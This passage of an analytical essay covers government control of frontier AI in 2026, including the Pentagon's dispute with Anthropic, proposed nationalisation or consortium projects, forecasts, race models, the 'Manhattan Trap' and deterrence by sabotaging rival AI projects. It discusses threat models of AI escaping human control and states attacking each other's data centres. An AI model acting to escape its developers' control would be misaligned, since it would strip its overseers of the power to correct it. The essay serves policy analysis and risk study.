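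The majority's reasoning could apply to many developers besides Anthropic. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivering it. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its own models and can update them, and OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts exclude some of the same uses. If the ruling stands, the government can use it against any supplier that builds refusals into a model.

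The ruling may not stand. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Anthropic's supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump sided with the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one, because it had reversed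 panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Whatever the court decides, the Pentagon has not obtained the unrestricted version of Claude it originally wanted. Anthropic still holds the model's weights, decides how to train it and can refuse a use. The rest of the federal government may still buy Anthropic's products. The company's 2025 Pentagon contract had a ceiling of $200 million, about a quarter of 1% of its annualised revenue in October 2026, so losing it hardly mattered. Losing defence contractors as customers could cost more, but it didn't prevent Anthropic from completing the largest share sale by an AI company.

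The Pentagon could also do without Anthropic, because several rivals offered similar models. If only one company had AGI, that company would be in a much stronger position, and a government would have more reason to use forceful measures because it couldn't get the system elsewhere.

### Security rules and a power to block

Seemingly technical security requirements can give a state real influence. A government could insist that a frontier company keep its model weights in guarded buildings and let the intelligence agencies vet its staff. The company would still choose what to train and whom to serve, but the state would decide who could work there, which matters because the leading laboratories employ many foreigners. The state could also use the same rules to decide which countries' customers can use the model.

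Testing gives a state more control if it can block a model that fails. The US tests of 2026 are voluntary, so a company could still release a model that the government had found to be dangerous. Anthropic, Amodei's company, has drafted a bill that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. This threshold for blocking a model in advance wouldn't make smaller harms legal, and a company that caused 49 deaths would still face the courts. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) therefore describes the bill unfairly as permission to kill up to 50 people at a time.

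A better objection is that nobody can measure in advance how many deaths a model would cause if released. A test can show that a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, but the number of victims depends on who asks, what equipment they have and whether the police catch them. Regulators would have to make a judgement, and developers would dispute it. Power over releases also comes late if a company can use its best model internally for months before releasing it. To control AGI, a state would also need the power to stop training or internal use.

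### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

As of November, the Trump administration had not asked for a power to block. On 29 September it agreed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six AI and chip companies, which promised internal controls, external audits and regular discussions of safety standards. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* describes the framework as voluntary. The companies keep the weights and make every decision about them. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the Accord gives the government no way to make the company fix it.

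Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name is misleading, because the Force is a committee and "Super Intelligence" covers any AI, from spam filters to AGI. An executive order signed on the day of the Accord tells federal agencies to use the term wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so its report is due in early February 2027. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the Force will not act as a research laboratory.

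Its membership suggests that security will be important in the report. Hegseth is a member, and one of the three vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who oversaw the removal of Claude. The other two run the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. According to Outlook India, the intelligence agencies have also been asking for a bigger role in testing advanced models, and their director will now help decide whether they get it.

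But little about the Force points to a government takeover. Its charter directs it to consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report break-ins, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has cited its approach to risk management and the Federal Reserve's as models. Both agencies supervise private firms that still make their own business decisions. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. That is a real weakness, because the president set up the Force in a day and the next one could abolish it as quickly. If the report recommends even a narrow mandatory duty, that would move the administration away from its preference for voluntary commitments.

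### Shares in AI companies

In June 2026 Trump said that the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI would donate shares to the government under a proposed "Public Wealth Fund", but that Anthropic did not take part. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company.

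A small stake in a company mainly brings a government money rather than control. The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. China's state AI fund kept its voting rights in DeepSeek, but the founder still appears to run the company. Owning shares also gives a government a reason to regulate the company less strictly, because it profits when the shares rise.

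A "golden share" gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, however small the holding. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions proposals for golden shares that governments could use when public safety is at risk, and for publicly held non-voting shares that would pay citizens part of the profits. These solve separate problems, since a company that pays citizens dividends can still be dangerous, and a regulator can veto a release without owning anything. A golden share may be easier to get than a law if a company needs help from the state, such as a loan.

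Buying a controlling stake would be extremely expensive. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of its share sale, half of Anthropic would cost

$$0.5 \times \$1{,}500\text{ billion} = \$750\text{ billion}$$

which is about 70% of the defence budget that the Senate's spending committee proposed for 2027. Half of OpenAI would cost another $625 billion at the valuation it has sought. Congress could demand shares as a form of tax instead, though the owners would certainly sue. A stock-market crash would make the purchase cheaper.

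### Compulsion and consortium

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Trump and Biden both used it during the Covid pandemic. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened both to use it against Anthropic and to call the company a supply chain risk. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because the government was treating Claude as both essential and dangerous.

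The act works best for things a company already makes. A government could use it to get priority access to chips or to a model. It is much less certain that a government could make a developer train a new model with different safeguards, and Anthropic would have argued in court that it could not. President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Compulsion also would not stop engineers from resigning and possibly joining a rival.

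A consortium would involve less confrontation. The government would bring several laboratories into one project, perhaps with a joint board, without having to choose a single winner. Participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop thought this might avoid a vote on massive spending, since the companies already have the money and the state would mainly coordinate. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. That promise is a weak basis for a national project, because OpenAI would decide whether the rival qualified.

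The agreement would have to settle who keeps the combined weights and who can refuse military uses. The companies would also have reason to hold back some of their best methods, because they expect to compete with each other again when the project ends.

### Nationalisation: the debate in 2026

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to own the AI companies. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic who has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Hubinger's colleague Jacob Coxon, who quit over the danger. Ackerman argues that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud to raise their share prices, and that a few rich owners shouldn't make the decision in either case.

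This is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect the companies and for giving someone else the power to stop them, but it doesn't show that the government should own them. An inspector with access to the laboratories could settle which of Ackerman's two explanations is right. A state that owned the models would face the same technical problem of making them safe, and it could also misuse them.

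In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing. (Others use "soft nationalisation" for control through contracts and security rules, which can exist without government ownership.) Thierer argues that competition among many firms shows which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would end up choosing the firms and the technical methods.

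DARPA's failed bet on expert systems supports Thierer on technical methods. But he groups together measures that would do very different amounts of harm. A government with 5% of OpenAI and no veto would have very little power to choose the company's methods. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry, which would address the distribution of wealth better than they would address a single AI system that a state considers a threat to its security.

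Amodei's company wants something between the two: private ownership, with a public power to block dangerous models. Governments could also control the inputs. Kim recalls the dam that President Wilson began building on the Tennessee River during the First World War to power the production of explosives. In 1921 Henry Ford tried to buy the government's factories and lease the dam, but Congress refused and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company. A government that owned enough of the data centres could decide how much computing each developer got without owning any of the developers. The Pentagon's stalled request for $46 billion of AI infrastructure would have been a small step in that direction.

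Nationalisation could also be temporary. President Wilson took control of the US railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in 1920. But a change of control could do more damage to an AI company than to a railway, because the company's value depends on developing its next model. If a quarter of the research staff left in protest, the government would still have an excellent model but would be badly placed to build its successor.

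### States, firms and researchers

Jade Leung's *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2019 Oxford dissertation, helps explain why governments can't simply pick the strongest means on the list. Leung treats the politics of a strategic technology as a relationship between states, firms and researchers, whose interests only sometimes align. She argues that American technology firms used to rely on the state to fund their research and buy their products, so their interests largely matched the state's. By the late 2010s, the five biggest defence contractors together spent less than half as much on research as companies such as Microsoft and Google. Control over strategic technologies had shifted towards multinational firms with customers worldwide.

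The Anthropic dispute fits this account, because Anthropic grew after losing the Pentagon as a customer, a loss that would put a defence contractor out of business. On Leung's account, a state would regain influence if companies again needed something that only the state could supply, such as money after a crash or protection from foreign spies.

Researchers could obstruct a government's plans for AGI by quitting or refusing to do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire even though its management had wanted the work. A consortium or takeover could fail in the same way even if it satisfied officials and shareholders, particularly as a few hundred people may hold most of the knowledge it needs.

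### What past innovations suggest

One way to estimate the chance of government control is to count how often governments controlled earlier innovations. Bill Anderson-Samways, a policy researcher, compiled a list of important innovations from 1886 to 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. He chose technologies that resemble AGI in being widely useful, very ambitious, or useful to both civilians and armies. The table applies the 50% test of control to an adapted version of his list. It includes fractions because several parties shared control of some innovations.

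| Group of innovations | Number | Controlled by the US government | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| During a world war or the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costing at least $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

AGI will probably be expensive, and relations between the United States and China are tense, so the higher figures may be more relevant. But counting each expensive innovation three times as much as a cheap one raises the overall rate only to 31%. The increases for expense and for conflict should not be added together, because wars are a large part of why governments pay for expensive projects.

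The groups are also tiny. If the cases were a random sample, the standard error of the difference between war and peace would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{15.5}+\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{12}} \approx 0.17$$

or 17 percentage points, which is slightly more than the difference itself. Among the expensive innovations, a single case coded the other way would change the share from 38% to 25% or 50%.

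Some cases could easily be classified differently. The list counts the aeroplane as private because the Wright brothers had no government employer, but by the Second World War Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were building aircraft to government orders. It also gives the US government no credit for decoding the human genome, though the government started that project, paid for most of it and directed much of it. Counting both as government-controlled would raise the total to 9.7 out of 27.5, or 35%.

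How to classify the aeroplane depends on whether "the invention" is the first flight at Kitty Hawk or the bomber fleets of 1944, so the problem is not only one of coding. AGI has the same ambiguity. Neural networks began with a few academics, but hardly anyone would say that this settles who controls GPT-6 Astra. The entries are also unevenly chosen. They range from the whole field of nanotechnology to a single technique for letting a virus infect new hosts, yet omit the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Given these flaws, the record can't support a starting point more exact than somewhere between a fifth and two-fifths.

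### The 2025 forecasting workshop

Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, then asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy to forecast the US government's role. The experts had experience at places such as the Pentagon, the CIA and AI companies. The group met online for three hours. Each participant made a private forecast, saw the others' forecasts and reasons, looked at historical data, discussed the disagreements and forecast again. They didn't have to reach a consensus, and the result is the average of their final forecasts.

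The milestone was a system called AIR-10, which makes research on AI algorithms ten times as fast. In principle, one could test for it by giving some research teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results blind. It might not count as AGI, since it could excel at AI research but still be useless at law. But it could probably help its owner build AGI soon afterwards.

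Participants put the chance that the US government would lead the project at 34%, assuming that someone in the United States would develop AIR-10 by the end of 2035. The forecasters' average was 28% and the experts' was 40%. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model.

They divided the 34% among five forms that can't overlap.

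| Form of the project | Probability | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | The government needn't pick a winner | Rivals may work badly together |
| One private contractor | 9% | Companies already want to build it and would gain funding | Congress may be slow to pay |
| One government laboratory | 4% | The state could ban private AGI research and hire the staff | Public laboratories are far behind in chips and talent |
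| Nationalisation during the project | 4% | A disaster could make the state act suddenly | Officials may not realise what a training run will produce |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A rival country's breakthrough could call for a quick response | Companies want to build it anyway |

The consortium and contractor scenarios make up 23 of the 34 points, so even if the government leads, private researchers will probably do most of the work, and probably willingly. The figure for nationalisation is low partly because the definition is narrow. It excludes companies that the government seizes before the final project begins, which count as government laboratories, and companies that it seizes after training, which do not count at all.

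The participants also gave a 46% chance that a government-led project would be under the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, as opposed to a civilian body like the Energy Department. Multiplying the two averages gives

$$0.34 \times 0.46 \approx 0.16$$

so the workshop implies roughly a one-in-six chance that American military or intelligence officials control the first AIR-10. That is a much higher figure than the public record of military AI programmes would suggest. It is plausible only because control doesn't require the armed forces to train anything themselves.

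Anderson-Samways and Delaney report that the average participant's 90% range for the main question ran from 11% to 61%, and that the discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The historical data had slightly more effect, and eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing them. The data covered 35 American innovations in five groups. The government had led 78% of the largest projects but only 23% of past advances in AI. A simple statistical model that weighted the groups equally put the chance of a government-led AIR-10 at 59%. The participants' final estimates were far lower, mainly because they thought the US government would leave AI to companies and might be too slow if the milestone came within a few years.

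The workshop's participants considered a consortium along the lines of the Manhattan Project the most likely form of government project. The economist Sebastien Laye misreads the workshop in Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), where he claims it confirmed that a second Manhattan Project was not feasible. Laye wants the state to set targets, coordinate computing and provide security. He is certain that this would produce AIR-10 within a year, but gives no evidence.

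### Metaculus, and why the estimates differ

Metaculus has several questions about who will build AGI or take control of it. The dates show how old each forecast is.

| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the first AGI's research group be part of a for-profit corporation? | October 2026 | 129 | 87% |
| Will it be part of a government project? | October 2026 | 97 | 11% |
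| Will it be part of a nationalised organisation? | December 2024 | 69 | 12% |
| Will the US government take control of any US AI company or project before 2029? | November 2025 | 82 | 20% |
| When will a Manhattan or Apollo project for AGI begin? | October 2026 | 91 | February 2028 (median) |

In late 2025, Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gave Google's parent Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%, which left 26% for everyone else. Those figures came from 61 people almost a year before GPT-6 Astra, and the leading company has changed since. They are more useful as evidence that forecasters don't expect any one company to win than as a ranking.

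The answers are slightly inconsistent, because nationalisation got a slightly higher probability than a government project, even though a nationalised organisation should nearly always count as part of one. Different people answered the questions at different times, which is enough to explain a gap of one or two points. The forecasts also change slowly. In February 2025, Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) gave a government project a 10% probability. That forecast rose by one point over the next twenty months, although the Pentagon blacklisted a leading developer and the president talked about buying shares in others. Only seven more people made forecasts in that time, so many of the forecasts may be old.

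Metaculus's 11% and the workshop's 34% are closer than they seem. The Metaculus question covers only who develops AGI, so a company that builds it under a government contract or a legal order might still count as for-profit. Among the workshop's scenarios, only the government laboratory and nationalisation clearly put the researchers inside the government, and together they total 8%. A consortium could count either way, and including all 14 points for it raises the total to 22%. The Metaculus figure falls between 8% and 22%.

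The workshop's 34% also applies only if the milestone is reached in the United States. If there were an 80% chance of that, the unconditional figure would be 27%, close to the historical rate of 28%, which covers innovations from anywhere in the world. This agreement is partly luck, because the historical rate depends heavily on a few coding decisions. The 20% from Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) is for a different event, in which the government takes control of a company by the end of 2028, whether or not that company is building the first AGI.

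A probability of around 20% for US government control of the first AGI now looks more reasonable than 34%. Four workshop participants worried in 2025 that AI would advance faster than Washington could organise a project. Since then the companies' models have improved greatly and no project has begun. The Metaculus medians show the same problem. If a crash programme started in February 2028 and took about three and a half years, as the Manhattan Project did, it would finish in August 2031, nine months after the median date for AGI. A government project by 2027 or 2028, as Aschenbrenner predicted, would leave more time only if it began near the start of that period.

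The chance that the government takes control soon after a company builds AGI must be higher. Three of the workshop's participants thought the US government was more likely to acquire a system once it existed and officials could see its importance. Every means on the list would then be easier to justify, and the government would no longer have to guess which company will succeed. It would have to move quickly, though, because the company could already be selling access to millions of customers or using the system to build a better one.

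## How competition between developers affects accident risk

Any developer of AGI could lose control of its system, or release it before finding out what it can do. Testing takes time, so a developer that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to test less. This suggests one developer would be safer than several, but if the United States merged its companies into one project, that project would still have China as a rival, and the merger might make the rivalry worse.

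### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the problem. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c-s$, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

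A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival succeeds, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. If $e$ is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can win only by going below $s-\Delta$, which gives it a payoff of just under $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $s(1-e)$, the leader's chance of success times what that success is worth to the follower. The follower therefore holds back as long as

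$$s(1-e) \ge s-\Delta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win. This level is its lead divided by the enmity, $\Delta/e$, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, so there is a 75% chance of disaster. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.05, but its expected payoff would then be just under 0.05, and it gets 0.05 by letting the leader win ($0.25 \times 0.2$).

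If the lead stays at 0.2 and the enmity halves to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$ and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Doubling the lead instead would have the same effect.

Both examples describe the best case, because a leader who expects the follower to cut corners regardless may have to lower its safety level below $\Delta/e$ to stay ahead.

### More teams and more information

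For races with more than two teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's skill at random between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$. When $\mu$ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions. The table uses their formulas to give the chance of disaster at $\mu = 2$, where the largest possible difference in skill is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

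| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

When capabilities are public, adding teams raises the risk of an accident because it shrinks the leader's margin over the second-best team. With $n$ teams, that margin averages $\mu/(n+1)$, so for $\mu = 2$ it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

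Surprisingly, the risk is at its lowest when no team knows anything about its position in the race. A team without this information sets its precautions for an average race, whereas a team that can see a rival close behind has to cut them.

Both patterns have exceptions. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. If skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

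The frontier companies are in one of the worse situations the model describes, because public test scores show roughly who is ahead and leads are short. There are still reasons for them to publish their results. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, which could raise enmity. Regulators also need the results to notice a dangerous AI system.

### What the model leaves out

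The model is a single race with one winner. Teams can't respond to each other over months, merge, or learn from a small accident before a large one. In the model, safety only slows a team down, whereas a real company may sell more if customers trust its AI. The model also treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone, so no team worries about lawsuits or losing customers after its own accident.

It also ignores every AI built after the first. Suppose each developer that reaches AGI has an independent 5% chance of losing control of it. With one developer the risk is 5%, and with five it is

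$$1-0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

This is another argument for fewer developers, and it holds even if they don't race. But it assumes that each developer's risk of an accident is independent of the others', which is doubtful. Developers that use similar methods will probably share the same flaws, in which case five of them are less than five times as dangerous as one. The first developer's AGI might also help protect against the others.

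The model's biggest gap is that it treats all teams as equally hostile to one another, which matters a great deal for a proposal to merge only the American teams.

### One American project or several?

In a hypothetical race between three American companies and one Chinese company, with public information, $\mu = 2$ and an enmity of 1, merging the three American companies reduces the chance of disaster from 61% to 42%. But American companies are probably less hostile to one another than to China. Google, for example, holds shares in Anthropic and profits if Anthropic does well. If enmity averages 0.5 among the four teams and rises to 1 when only one American and one Chinese team remain, the merger increases the risk from 39% to 42%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that removing the friendliest competitors may achieve very little.

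Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, finds the safety benefit of merging Western AGI projects uncertain. Merging would remove most domestic racing, though teams inside the project might still compete. The benefit also depends on what would happen without a merger. Regulation could limit racing between separate companies, and competition can improve safety when companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or win customers with a more reliable product.

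The effect of a single American project on the race with China is harder to predict. By pooling American chips, the project could move faster and build a bigger lead, then use that lead to slow down. Forethought thinks the best time to slow down would be between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is most valuable. But China might merge its own companies in response, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could also slow the American project.

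A project with a large lead might not use it to slow down. If Congress had funded the project to beat China, its director would find it hard to announce a six-month pause while ahead. This seems the strongest objection to the claim that merging creates room for caution, because the argument used to win funding also makes it politically difficult to stop.

Security is a better reason to merge. A single project has fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder, and a very large project has many employees and buildings they could get in through. Forethought expects merging to do more to stop lesser thieves than to stop China, which has the resources and would have an even stronger motive. The government could also give several companies much of the same protection without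 merging them.

If American developers merged into one project and it chose a safety method that didn't work, no other American developer would be trying a different one. Keeping developers separate currently gives only limited protection against this, because the leading companies mostly use variants of the same training methods.

The loss of outside scrutiny could matter more. Rivals and independent testers now examine models that anyone can buy and often find faults that the developer missed or played down, but they couldn't examine a secret system.

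Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a centralised American project, based partly on interviews with experts. Several of them try to replace the checks that competition and publicity provide:

- Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities.
- Either staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and development would stop at set checkpoints until the project had made a positive case that continuing was safe.
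- A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to refuse the training of a new model or wider permissions for an existing one.
- Internal auditors would check how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

The other three features are a group to follow foreign AI programmes and prepare for crises, research into ways to verify an international agreement, and limits on how far AI may automate the project's own research.

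For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Delivering warnings quickly is the easier part of the problem, since the president could get one within minutes and still decide to continue.

The board matters most because it could say no. But Congress could weaken it, and a president who wants to move fast could appoint members who agree with him. The Pentagon's failure to fill its own office for responsible AI isn't encouraging.

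Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, which is a separate danger from accidents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is also sceptical of merging. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to escape human control by default. The table gives some of their ratings.

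| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| American national project | High | Low | High |
| Companies under light regulation | High | High | Medium |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low |

People who favour a halt made these ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements. They rate the danger of losing control as high under both a national project and private companies. On this view, a merger helps keep AI away from terrorists but does little to prevent the developer's own accidents.

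### The Manhattan Trap

If a national project would be as dangerous as a race between companies, the main argument for it is that China would otherwise win. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say this argument needs two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first country to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They don't defend either one, but argue that anyone who accepts both should be afraid to race.

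The first danger is war. A decisive advantage would have to include the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival would see a project seeking one as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, hoping to keep the conflict limited. Spying creates a dilemma for the United States, because China could erase the American lead by stealing the project's results but would have more reason to attack if it couldn't steal them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

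Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence can do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The American project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for a project so large. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

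The second danger is loss of control. If AI improved gradually, other countries would keep up, so a decisive advantage depends on very fast improvement. That leaves little time to find out whether safety methods developed for earlier systems work on the new one. An accident would also be worse, because a system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. The third danger is that a superintelligence that stayed under control would give a few people too much power in their own country.

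Given these dangers, they replace the prisoner's dilemma with a "trust dilemma", in which a country would rather hold back as long as its rival does too. Their payoffs for countries A and B are below, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(In the paper's own table, the numbers in the two mixed cells are the other way round. Read in the usual order, that would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, which isn't the game the text describes.)

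Let $p$ be the probability that B holds back. Country A should hold back too if

$$10p > 2p + (1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

So A needs only 11% confidence that its rival will show restraint, and even very imperfect inspections could provide that. But this assumes that mutual restraint has a payoff of 10. If the payoff is only 3, A needs 50% confidence, which two suspicious governments may not reach.

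Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if inspections reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

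In the race model, an enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe. Not everyone in an arms race feels that way. When physicists discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk ending humanity.

The argument works well against people who expect total military dominance and still call the race safe, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to lead in AI for ordinary economic reasons. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

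Verification is the weakest part of the case. Its proponents expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI and to have few links to the rest of the economy. But in 2026 the most capable known models are commercial products, and the data centres that train them also serve customers. An inspector would have to find out what the chips are computing, which is much more intrusive than counting buildings. Proponents concede that verification would be harder if developers could train with less computing power or spread the work over many sites.

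*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Such models show that restraint can be rational, but they can't show that real governments see the payoffs that way.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might also restrain each other through threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja later defended the idea against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

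Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three premises. He assumes that the United States leads and China threatens, and gives a probability for each premise if the earlier ones are true:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China will then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
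3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Together they give

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$$

or about a one-in-four chance that this kind of deterrence slows AI down.

The first premise is plausible because a small lead could grow quickly once AI did most AI research, and China would probably notice in time through spying. But even superintelligence might struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and a few dozen surviving warheads would deter an attack. Many influential people in China also doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence, so the government might not be alarmed by American progress even if it noticed it.

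On the second premise, China could start with cyberattacks and move on to covert damage to power lines, the assassination of researchers, missile strikes and finally nuclear weapons. It would have a motive, since no promise the United States made before superintelligence would bind it once nobody could resist it. The main reply is that the threat isn't believable. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay from a RAND researcher, objects that neither country could make the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons.

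China would also have no obvious moment to attack, because the United States could add chips month by month without any single step seeming worth a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can deter too, and that China could show its limits by escalating slowly. Even so, 60% seems high while at least three American companies are at the frontier and train in many places. Sabotage that stopped one for six months would mostly help the others.

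The third premise depends on American politics. Most voters would probably prefer a deal to a nuclear war, particularly if China accepted limits on its own AI. But hawks might treat any deal as surrender, and the government might believe it could keep developing AI in underground or scattered data centres.

Even if all three premises held, each side would still need to see what the other was doing for the arrangement to work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the key assumption that outsiders can detect and stop AI progress at some level before anyone builds a system smarter than people. According to Barnett and Scher, security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to look inside and interfere.

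The best argument for a merged American project is stronger security, but a project that kept out Chinese hackers would remove China's mildest means of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. It also predicts that deterrence would slow AI rather than stop it permanently. A merger would also give China one target instead of several.

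### Company pauses in 2026

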